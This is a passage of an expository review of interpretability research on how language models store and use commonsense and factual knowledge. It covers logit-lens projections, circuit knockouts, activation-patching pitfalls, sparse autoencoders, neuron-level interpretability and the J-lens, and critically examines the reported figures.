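A head that promotes words related to Harry Potter in general raises "fictional", "wizard" and "British" together, so the share for "fictional" stays about the same. The measure therefore picks out heads that favour "fictional" over the alternatives.

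In a knockout experiment, researchers disable one component of a model to see what the model can no longer do. They need to compare the result with the effect of disabling a random component, just as they need to compare deleting a direction from the activations with deleting a random direction.

Projection onto the vocabulary, also called the logit lens, reads internal states without changing them. A model normally converts only its final activations into word probabilities. Researchers can apply the same conversion to a state x from an earlier layer, or to the output of a single head or MLP layer:

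p = softmax(W_U · norm(x)).

Here norm rescales the activations, the matrix W_U turns them into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a head's output gives high scores to "Hogwarts" and "wizards", the head is probably adding information about Harry Potter.

The method works less well in early layers, because W_U fits the activations of the last layer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that this mismatch can obscure what early components do. Projection also expresses everything as single words, so it can't fully express an idea that no single word covers, such as "does not exist and so cannot board a plane".

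### Can Harry Potter book a flight?

Wang and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) and Llama 2 7B (32 layers). They took 1,000 random questions from each of StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, and prompted the models to write out their reasoning before answering. In one response, Gemma wrote that Harry Potter is fictional and fictional characters cannot book flights, so Harry Potter cannot book one and the answer is no. The researchers traced this response backwards from "no" and found three stages.

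The model first gathers facts about the subject. Just before the name "Harry Potter" in the question, projection shows almost nothing related to the later answer. At the name, it shows both the fact the model will use ("fictional") and alternatives such as "wizard" and "British". On average across the questions, the alternatives are more prominent at this point, which makes sense because the model has not yet reached the mention of the airline. By the end of the question, the fact the model will use is more prominent.

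The model then retrieves and ranks these facts. When it chooses the next word after writing "Harry Potter is a", attention heads copy information from the name and from the end of the question. One head's output projects onto "Hogwarts" and "wizard", and another's onto "British" and "London". The attention layers as a whole favour neither the eventual choice nor the alternatives, but the MLP layers favour the eventual choice, most strongly at layer 37, where it becomes clearly dominant.

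When the model begins its conclusion with the word "Thus", layers 30 to 34 already carry a strong signal for the correct answer, before the model has written "cannot". The signal has almost disappeared by the last layer, presumably because the next word is "Harry". When the model reaches the final answer, its attention heads mostly copy from "cannot". The signals for "yes" and "no" stay similar until layer 34, where the correct one becomes stronger. This last step may involve very little reasoning, since the text already contains the conclusion.

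The knockouts support this account. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered the probability of the chosen fact or the final answer by 30% to 60%, while disabling ten random heads lowered it by 2% at most. Disabling MLP layer 37 in Gemma lowered the probability of the chosen fact by 42%, and disabling layer 20 in Llama lowered it by 52%. The MLP results are weaker evidence because the team gives no comparison with other MLP layers.

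On CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, the first stage was less prominent, probably because the questions list the possible answers. In one question, the model must choose what struck an artist who suddenly began to paint, and the options include sadness, anxiety and inspiration. Attention heads copy the options from the question, and MLP layers raise "inspiration" above the others.

### Picking the wrong fact

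Wang and colleagues also examined 167 StrategyQA questions that Gemma got wrong. Gemma picked an irrelevant or incorrect fact in 74% of them, left gaps in its reasoning in 20%, drew the wrong conclusion from correct reasoning in 5%, and analysed the wrong thing in 1%.

One of these questions is whether Persephone would be a good consultant to a landscape architect. Gemma wrote that Persephone is the Greek goddess of the underworld, which is true but unhelpful. The relevant fact is that she is also the goddess of spring. In such cases the right word was usually among the model's five most likely next words, so the team concludes that the model has the knowledge but ranks it too low.

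Yao and colleagues describe a similar failure in GPT-2, which output "Malaysian" as the name of Malaysia's currency. Support for both that word and the correct "Ringgit" had built up in the earlier layers, but an attention head then selected the wrong one. However, a word's place among the top five candidates is fairly weak evidence of usable knowledge. "Spring" could rank highly after "Persephone is the Greek goddess of" through simple association, even if nothing in the model connects spring with gardens.

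In one of two attempted repairs, the team found a direction in Gemma's activations that represents the right fact, multiplied it by five and added it at a late layer. This corrected 93% of the failures, but the team chose the direction using the correct reasoning supplied with the dataset. The result shows that Gemma usually reaches the right answer when given the right fact, a much easier task than finding the fact itself.

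In the other repair, they fine-tuned only the 32 most important heads and one MLP layer on StrategyQA, and compared this with fine-tuning the whole model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on StrategyQA and on three tests not used in training.

| Model and weights trained | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande | Average of the three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
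| Gemma 2 9B, all | +8.3 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, selected | +9.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, all | +14.8 | −13.5 | −8.9 | −2.8 | −8.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, selected | +16.0 | −4.2 | −4.7 | +5.6 | −1.1 |

The paper gives an average transfer gain of 2.6 points for Gemma, but the accuracies it reports average out to a gain of 1.8, most of it from WinoGrande. It also describes the Llama results as similar, although Llama got worse on two of the three tests. Selective training beat full training in every column, perhaps because it changes only about 3% of the weights and so disturbs less of what the model already does. To show that these particular heads matter, the team would have to train 32 random heads and a different MLP layer for comparison.

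In further experiments, the team trained on CommonsenseQA or Social IQa instead, but the results for Llama are inconclusive. The paper lists identical Llama accuracies for both training datasets, under different test names, so at least one set of accuracies is probably a copying error.

### How much of this is common sense?

Answering StrategyQA questions depends mostly on encyclopedic knowledge of named things. The questions include whether The Hague borders several bodies of water, whether Sony beat Sega in the video game market, and whether Ganesha is associated with Thor. The paper's title refers to factual knowledge.

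In its answer about Harry Potter, Gemma writes that fictional characters can't book flights, which is a piece of common sense. But the published trace, which runs from "no" through "cannot" and "Thus" to "fictional" and then "Harry Potter", doesn't include that sentence. It explains how the model came to call Harry Potter fictional, but not what in the model connects being fictional with being unable to buy a ticket.

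The other two tests are closer to everyday knowledge, and the trace is less informative for them. It shows that an MLP layer raises "inspiration" above "anxiety", but not what the layer encodes about artists. In the clearest everyday example, from WinoGrande, John can't run the entire length of a track because he is used to the field, and the model must say which of the two is short. The original Gemma wrote that the track must be shorter, "as he struggles to run its entire length". After selective training, it wrote that the track must be longer. This is better reasoning about distance, but one example can't show whether the training improved the ranking of facts or something else.

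### Attention heads that respond to plausibility

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Ryu, 2023) studied a simpler task that depends more directly on common sense. The sentences came from an experiment on human reading. In one, Sue remembers the plate that a butler with a cup accidentally shattered. Other versions replace the plate with a letter, the cup with a tie, or both. Plates can shatter and letters can't, so the word "shattered" should be less surprising after "plate" than after "letter".

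The measure of surprise is

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | the preceding words),

so each extra bit means that the model gave the word half the probability. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, an implausible object such as "letter" added an estimated 4.81 bits. That makes "shattered" about 28 times less likely.

Ryu then looked for attention heads that gave more weight to the plausible noun when processing the verb. Eighteen heads, spread across most of the network, did so more than 70% of the time, both for the thing that broke (plate over letter) and for the thing the butler was holding (cup over tie). The cup doesn't shatter in the sentence, so these heads seem to respond to the association between "cup" and "shattered" regardless of what shattered. People make a weaker version of the same mistake, reading the verb slightly faster when the irrelevant noun fits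 it.

Knockouts showed how much the heads mattered.

| Version of GPT-2 | Extra surprisal after an implausible object (bits) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.81 |
| 18 random heads disabled (average of 100 sets) | 2.40 |
| 18 plausibility heads disabled | 0.77 |
| One plausibility head disabled (head 10 in layer 0) | 1.29 |

Disabling the 18 plausibility heads nearly eliminated the effect, but most of that result comes from one head in the first layer, which had not stood out in the search for heads that favour plausible nouns. To see what else this head does, Ryu disabled each of GPT-2's 144 heads in turn and measured how well the model predicted a Hans Christian Andersen story. Disabling this head raised the average surprisal from 5.47 to 7.27 bits per word, whereas for 95% of heads the change was less than 0.1 bits. The head that matters most for plausibility is therefore also important for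 predicting almost any text.

Random sets of 18 heads would include this head only about one time in eight, so they are not a fair comparison for a set that always includes it. A better test would disable the other 17 plausibility heads and leave this one active. The same problem may affect the knockouts by Wang and colleagues. Their ten heads matter far more than random ones for the answers they studied, but some of them could matter just as much for unrelated text, such as a weather report.

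### Circuits for fruit, objects and workplaces

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Yao and colleagues looked for circuits that recall particular kinds of knowledge, using two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama-style model. They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and disabled one connection e at a time. If o is the correct word, the importance of the connection is

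S(e) = log p(o) − log p(o without e).

They discarded every connection that scored below a threshold. What remained was the circuit.

In the main example, "The official language of France is", some heads in the circuit attend to "France" and others to "language". One head of each kind feeds into MLP layer 17, after which "French" becomes the most likely next word. Disabling a head that attends to the country made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, so the model still produced a language but no longer matched it to the country. Disabling a head that attends to "language" made words such as "a" and "that" more likely.

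A good circuit should still work when every other connection in the model is disabled. Yao and colleagues tested this with commonsense facts about what category an object belongs to, what colour a fruit is inside, and where people in a given job work. The table shows how often the correct word was among GPT-2 Medium's ten most likely words, both for facts used to build the circuit and for new ones. The full model gets every fact in the first group right because the team chose only facts it got right.

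| Knowledge | Connections in circuit | Circuit alone, facts used to build it (%) | Full model, new facts (%) | Circuit alone, new facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of object | 102 | 68 | 64 | 52 |
| Inside colour of fruit | 433 | 20 | 93 | 13 |
| Place of work | 422 | 70 | 10 | 10 |

Across all 14 kinds of knowledge studied, the circuits averaged 47% on new facts and the full model 44%. On the three commonsense kinds, the circuits averaged 25% and the full model 56%. The circuit for object categories is fairly convincing. The one for fruit fails on most of the facts used to build it, so the search must have discarded much of what the model needs.

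The scoring may also overstate how well the full model does on fruit. English has only about a dozen common colour words, so a model that could predict only that a colour should come next could often get the right one into its top ten. The data cover only 36 fruits, split between building the circuit and testing it.

Yao and colleagues studied the circuits a model uses for encyclopedic questions and found that it doesn't always follow the steps a question implies. GPT-2 could answer questions such as what language people speak in the home country of Thierry Mugler, a French designer. In some cases it still answered correctly when the researchers deleted the words about the home country, so it seems to have gone straight from the name to the language. A person who read only the question and the answer would probably assume that the model had worked out the country first.

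### What happens next at the bowling alley?

The steps of everyday activities have a usual order, which people rarely spell out. *Towards Quantifying Commonsense Reasoning with Mechanistic Insights* (Joshi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from descriptions of 37 such activities, including baking a cake, washing dishes and going bowling. About 100 online workers described the steps of each activity. The team grouped equivalent steps, such as "get into your car" and "enter the car", and drew an arrow from one group to another wherever somebody listed them in that order. Any path through the graph is a plausible way to do the activity.

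A program can turn these paths into about 10¹⁷ questions per activity. Each gives the first few steps and asks which of two steps comes next. People answered 95% of a sample correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 94.3%.

To find where a model makes this choice, Joshi and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts with the same two options but different earlier steps, so that the right answer to one prompt is wrong for the other. In an invented example about bowling, the options are "roll the ball" and "return the shoes". The first is right if the person has just picked up a ball, and the second is right if the game is over. The team copied one layer's output from the model's run on the first prompt into its run on the second, and measured how far the choice moved towards the first prompt's answer. They held all other layers fixed, so this measures only the layer's direct effect on the output.

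The experiment used phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. The first 20 layers had almost no effect on the model's choice, which began to shift at layer 20. The effect was largest at layer 26. The pattern was similar for all 37 activities. Prompts made of random words gave a much less distinct peak than the matched prompts did.

The layers with the largest effects are probably where phi-2 chooses between the letters A and B, but it may determine what happens at a bowling alley in other layers. This method would miss an early layer that supplies that knowledge to a later one without directly affecting the output.

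Phi-2 is also a weak model for this experiment, since it answered only about 61% of the questions correctly and random guessing would get 50%. The team traced only questions it got right, but if phi-2 either knew each answer or guessed at random, about two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Joshi and colleagues call their result a "weak signal" that the choice happens in particular layers, and they leave the search for a full circuit to others.

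### When patching misleads

Disabling part of a model can understate how much that part matters, because other parts may compensate. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which do little until researchers disable a more important head, and then partly replace it. In one earlier experiment, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributed ten points to a word's score would appear to contribute only three. A small drop in the score therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't using the disabled part.

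Testing components one at a time can also hide how they work together. Suppose that disabling either of two attention heads lowers the score of the right answer by one point. Disabling both will lower it by two points if the heads contribute independently, but might lower it by ten if each can largely compensate for the loss of the other. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that a proposed mechanism can match every measurement of individual components but still be wrong about what happens when two heads change together.

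Results can also depend on the experimental method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure of success, or the way of damaging the prompt, could lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommends replacing words rather than adding noise, partly because noise may push a model into states that normal text never produces. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) disabled the same neurons in two ways, by setting their activations to zero and by resampling them, and the results disagreed completely. Yao and colleagues only set activations to zero, so some of their circuits might look different under another method.

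Patching can also change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this for interventions that change activations only along chosen directions. Such an intervention can switch on a usually dormant pathway, so that the researchers seem to have found the direction the model really uses. The steering experiment with Persephone is open to this objection, because adding a strong push towards "spring" may have produced the right answer by a route that Gemma never takes by itself.

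### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 using a standard test of grammar and memory. The model should prefer "Anna" as the next word in a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". After finding one circuit for this task, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

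The researchers found two circuits that each scored 100% with the rest of the network disabled. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, each about 4% of the total, and the two shared only 96. The researchers went on to find 20 good circuits, and as they found more, fewer connections were common to all of them. One circuit had only three connections, and the researchers could forbid any one of the three and still find another circuit that worked.

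Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from backup heads because the alternatives coexist in the normal model and don't need damage to activate them. Their figures make this less certain. When they disabled the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections were still working. Either those 96 are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. If it works only then, the search may have assembled a circuit that could do the task rather than found one that normally does.

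Commonsense knowledge is likely to make the problem worse, because the questions vary so much more. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), earlier work on this name task found that different sentence templates led to systematically different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles them all the same way. A model might recall the inside of a watermelon from one often-repeated phrase, but infer the inside of an unfamiliar melon from other melons. A circuit based on the average might describe neither process, which may be why the fruit circuit performed so badly.

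*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models, using questions in ordinary language. Equally good alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Researchers may therefore get more dependable circuits from questions a model answers confidently, though these questions reveal less about how it handles unfamiliar situations.

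### Everyday reasoning in newer models

Most recent studies of reasoning circuits use problems that are more formal than commonsense questions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, traces logical deductions over several written steps, and the earlier work it cites covers arithmetic, syllogisms and propositional logic. These problems have definite rules and answers, which makes a circuit easier to interpret. Each everyday question, however, may require a different piece of knowledge.

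Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 46 models and 142 people on everyday scenarios. One scenario was "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around", and the question was where the painting is now. It is still north of Ali, because turning around does not move the painting. Anyone who applies this rule should do equally well when Chicago replaces the painting. But people scored 58% on questions about nearby objects and 64% on those about distant places, and Gemma 4 12B also tended to do better on distant places.

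People averaged 71% accuracy over all the scenarios, and their errors closely matched Gemma's. Across the combinations of category and question format, the correlation between human accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so the errors were not simply due to carelessness.

To find out why the errors matched, Studdiford and Lupyan swapped single words in the scenarios and recorded which neurons responded. Some neurons were more sensitive to particular content, such as whether the landmark was a city or a painting, and others to the abstract structure of the situation. When the researchers disturbed each group, they found that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the models' agreement with people. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily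 on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can encode a general rule and still base its answers on particulars. But it applies mainly to the ways models resemble people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, and their answers followed the human pattern less closely. Content-sensitive neurons could produce the mistakes that models share with people, while structure-sensitive neurons produce many of the correct answers.

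Some of the shared mistakes may also be reasonable readings of an odd text. In another scenario, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The expected answer is that the soup gets colder, but people often say it gets warmer. Writers usually mention a stove only if it matters, so a reader may assume Ali is about to heat the soup. That assumption is common sense too, and a model that has learned it from stories would give the same answer for the same reason.

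## Can researchers list what a model knows, neuron by neuron or feature by feature?

Circuit studies trace how a model answers one question. To build a catalogue, researchers would instead record what each part of the model stands for, then look up "ice" much as Cyc's staff could look up a rule. They have tried this with single neurons and with features, which are directions in activation space. In 2026 several teams reported that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had believed. But so far researchers have mostly identified topics, and knowing that a model represents a topic doesn't show what the model has learned about it.

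### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP layer. Geva and colleagues described each such unit as a memory with a key and a value. Cataloguing a model's knowledge neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

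Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes two surveys from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

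The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one concept. It can represent many more if each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons and the combinations overlap.

Two neurons can represent three concepts, such as ice, bread and shoes, if the network gives each concept its own direction: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These are as far apart as three directions on a page can be. When the text is about bread, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A probe takes their dot product with each direction, which gives −0.5 for ice, 1 for bread and −0.5 for shoes, and removing the negative numbers leaves only bread. Neither neuron stands for bread alone. Superposition fails when too many concepts occur together. If all three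 are present, the activations add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is. It therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as ice, bread and shoes are from most sentences.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the overlapping directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

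f = ReLU(W_e x + b), x̂ = W_d f.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term measures how much the copy x̂ differs from the original. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the strength of each feature in use. Researchers usually fix each direction's length at one, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions.

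In the bread example, a dictionary that contains the three concept directions rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) exactly, using the bread feature at strength 1. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength, the total penalty is 0.1. A dictionary with one direction for each neuron, positive or negative, also rebuilds it exactly but needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total penalty of 0.137. Training therefore favours the dictionary with a direction for bread, but only because its total penalty is lower, as nothing in the objective refers to meaning.

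This causes some of the problems that *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Another is splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces "ice" with separate features for ice in drinks, ice on roads and ice hockey. Absorption causes the most trouble for anyone looking up beliefs. A feature for cold things may stop responding to ice, because the ice feature already covers it and training penalizes each additional active feature. Someone who checked the feature for cold things would not find ice, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat ice as cold.

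Researchers can get a plausible catalogue even from a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and some causal methods can all produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A random network can preserve patterns in its input text, so a feature that responds to ice may reflect little more than the word "ice". Researchers can run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model to see how much of the catalogue is due to training.

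### Writing and scoring the labels

A catalogue can have millions of entries, far too many for people to label. The OpenAI project of 2023 automated the work with language models, and most later methods follow a similar pattern:

1. Collect the passages on which a neuron or feature fires most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give only this description to a model and have it predict, word by word, how strongly the neuron will fire on new text.
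4. Score the description by how closely the predictions follow the real activations.

Suppose the description is "ice" and the new text mentions ice cubes in a glass and an icy road. The model predicts that the neuron will fire strongly at both. If the neuron fires only at the ice cubes, the score falls, and a better description would be "ice in drinks".

A description of what activates a neuron can miss how the neuron affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns John the Evangelist. The neuron's automatically generated description doesn't mention John, because it covers only the texts that activate the neuron.

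### What the catalogues contain

Most of the well-known features represent things, people and situations that a noun phrase can name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation and the awareness of being tested. Other features represent textual details such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line.

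Cammarata describes similar neurons for objects and people. In small image networks, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while larger networks have separate neurons for particular cars. A language model has a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its firing looked unrelated to the ship until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat".

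Causes are much harder to find in these examples. An entry for the Titanic shows that the model distinguishes this ship from others, but not whether the model encodes that an iceberg sank the ship, or that a hole below the waterline sinks ships in general. Everyday knowledge consists largely of general connections like this last one, which don't appear in a list of nouns.

### A feature for ice and the belief that ice melts

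A feature for ice should respond to "Ice melts when warmed", "Ice never melts when warmed" and "Is there any ice?". The feature represents a topic, so it is neither true nor false. The belief that ice melts when warmed has to connect ice, warmth and melting in the right way, and the model has to use that connection when it predicts, for example, what will happen to a snowman in warm weather.

In principle, a single neuron could act as a small rule about which word to expect. For example, it might fire when a text mentions both ice and warmth, and make the model more likely to predict "melt". Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggest that knowledge is usually more spread out. They found that making a model get a fact wrong typically requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

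That conclusion seems right for someone who already has a fact in mind and wants to see how the model recalls it. It is much less clear that anyone could work out a fact by starting from the neurons. Neurons for ice, water and cold would probably contribute to "ice melts", "ice floats" and "ice cools a drink", but they could contribute just as well to the false statement "ice sinks". The John neuron helps the model recall a fact about software and a fact about the Bible, but it doesn't contain either fact.

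Researchers have found features for many topics and some of the neurons that help recall particular facts. They have not found a feature or neuron that represents a commonsense proposition someone could read and check against the world.

### The J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues presented a way to read a model's internal states that uses the model's own vocabulary as the list of possible labels. It needs neither a trained dictionary nor the labelled sentences that a difference vector requires.

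For each layer, they measured how a slight change in the activations h affects the activations in the last layer, at the same word and at every later one. The result is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian. If raising one number by 0.01 raises a number in the last layer by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3. They averaged these tables over 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer, and applied it as follows:

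lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h)).

This is the logit lens, except that J first translates the state into the last layer's format. Because J is an average over many texts, the top words are the ones the state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call these word directions J-lens vectors. A state belongs to the "J-space" if it is the sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

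The clearest test uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the state alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

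A model can also use the same direction to answer several questions. Swapping the direction for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the correct new answer 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

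These experiments are much stronger evidence than a label on a feature, because they show that the model uses the concept of a spider to reach its answer. But after the swap, a later part of the model produced the number six, so that part must encode how many legs an ant has. The J-lens shows what the model is applying this knowledge to, but doesn't display the knowledge itself, which is stored in the weights.

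Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a reading containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. The lens can also show only concepts that have a one-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It can also show related words that aren't part of the situation. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

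The J-space also seems to play little part in routine processing. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. In another test, the team disabled the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each word across many layers. Accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to almost zero, but scores for choosing the odd one out and for multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed.

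Much of common sense is probably routine in this way. A model may predict that a frightened bird will fly off without any intermediate step that appears in the J-lens. The method is therefore most promising for everyday questions that take two steps, such as whether the thing a child left on a hot dashboard will still be solid by evening.

### Are neurons readable after all?

While Anthropic's researchers were studying directions, others returned to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. If so, researchers may not need a separate autoencoder.

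In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that grow by adding related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata now argues that even the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share. Cammarata also retrained that early image model, InceptionV1, with an improved architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new one.

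Cammarata gives figures from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3 32B. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative firing separately, and estimated that roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. The second choice matters a lot, because a broad enough label can make almost any group of related topics count as a single job.

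A technical paper followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen networks, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in three ways:

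- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The team disabled a neuron and put predicted activations in its place. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Models used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

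The first test is fairly easy to pass, since a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. The other two tests are more convincing, because they use the description to predict how strongly a neuron fires or to make it fire. None of the three tests measures what the model represents as true about Colorado.

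### Objections to the neuron work

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention and some sharp criticism, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

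Potts's criticism applies less well now than it did in October, because the November paper tests some of the claims directly. Hilton's figure can't resolve the question either, because there is no agreed way to measure such a percentage. It also doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, since someone could label nine out of ten neurons correctly and still understand almost nothing about how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

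The number of neurons involved is itself a serious problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%, which is Goodfire's limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The table gives the results for the four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts.

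| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, someone explaining a single word would have up to 286,000 labels to consider. Many questions need far fewer, because a neuron that matters for grammar may not affect the model's answer about whether ice melts. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of about 100 neurons can be enough for a narrow task. But researchers have to find the relevant neurons for each new question, which involves the same difficulties as circuit studies.

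The choice of text could also make the results look better than they are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on attempts to trick the model. The post also proposes a good minimum standard, that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt. For example, reporting that an "ice" neuron is active in a story about a skating rink fails that standard.

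### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already moved away from seeking a complete account. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, describes the team's shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team now judges its methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real goal.

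Part of the reason was that simple tools kept doing well. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda had also lost confidence in the larger goal. Wiblin's summary of an interview from the same year reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because the technical and practical barriers to reliably understanding what models are thinking are too great.

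This was a judgement about where to put effort, and other researchers disputed it. One commenter on the forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The neuron results of 2026 give this argument some support, since they came from basic questions about how networks are organised.

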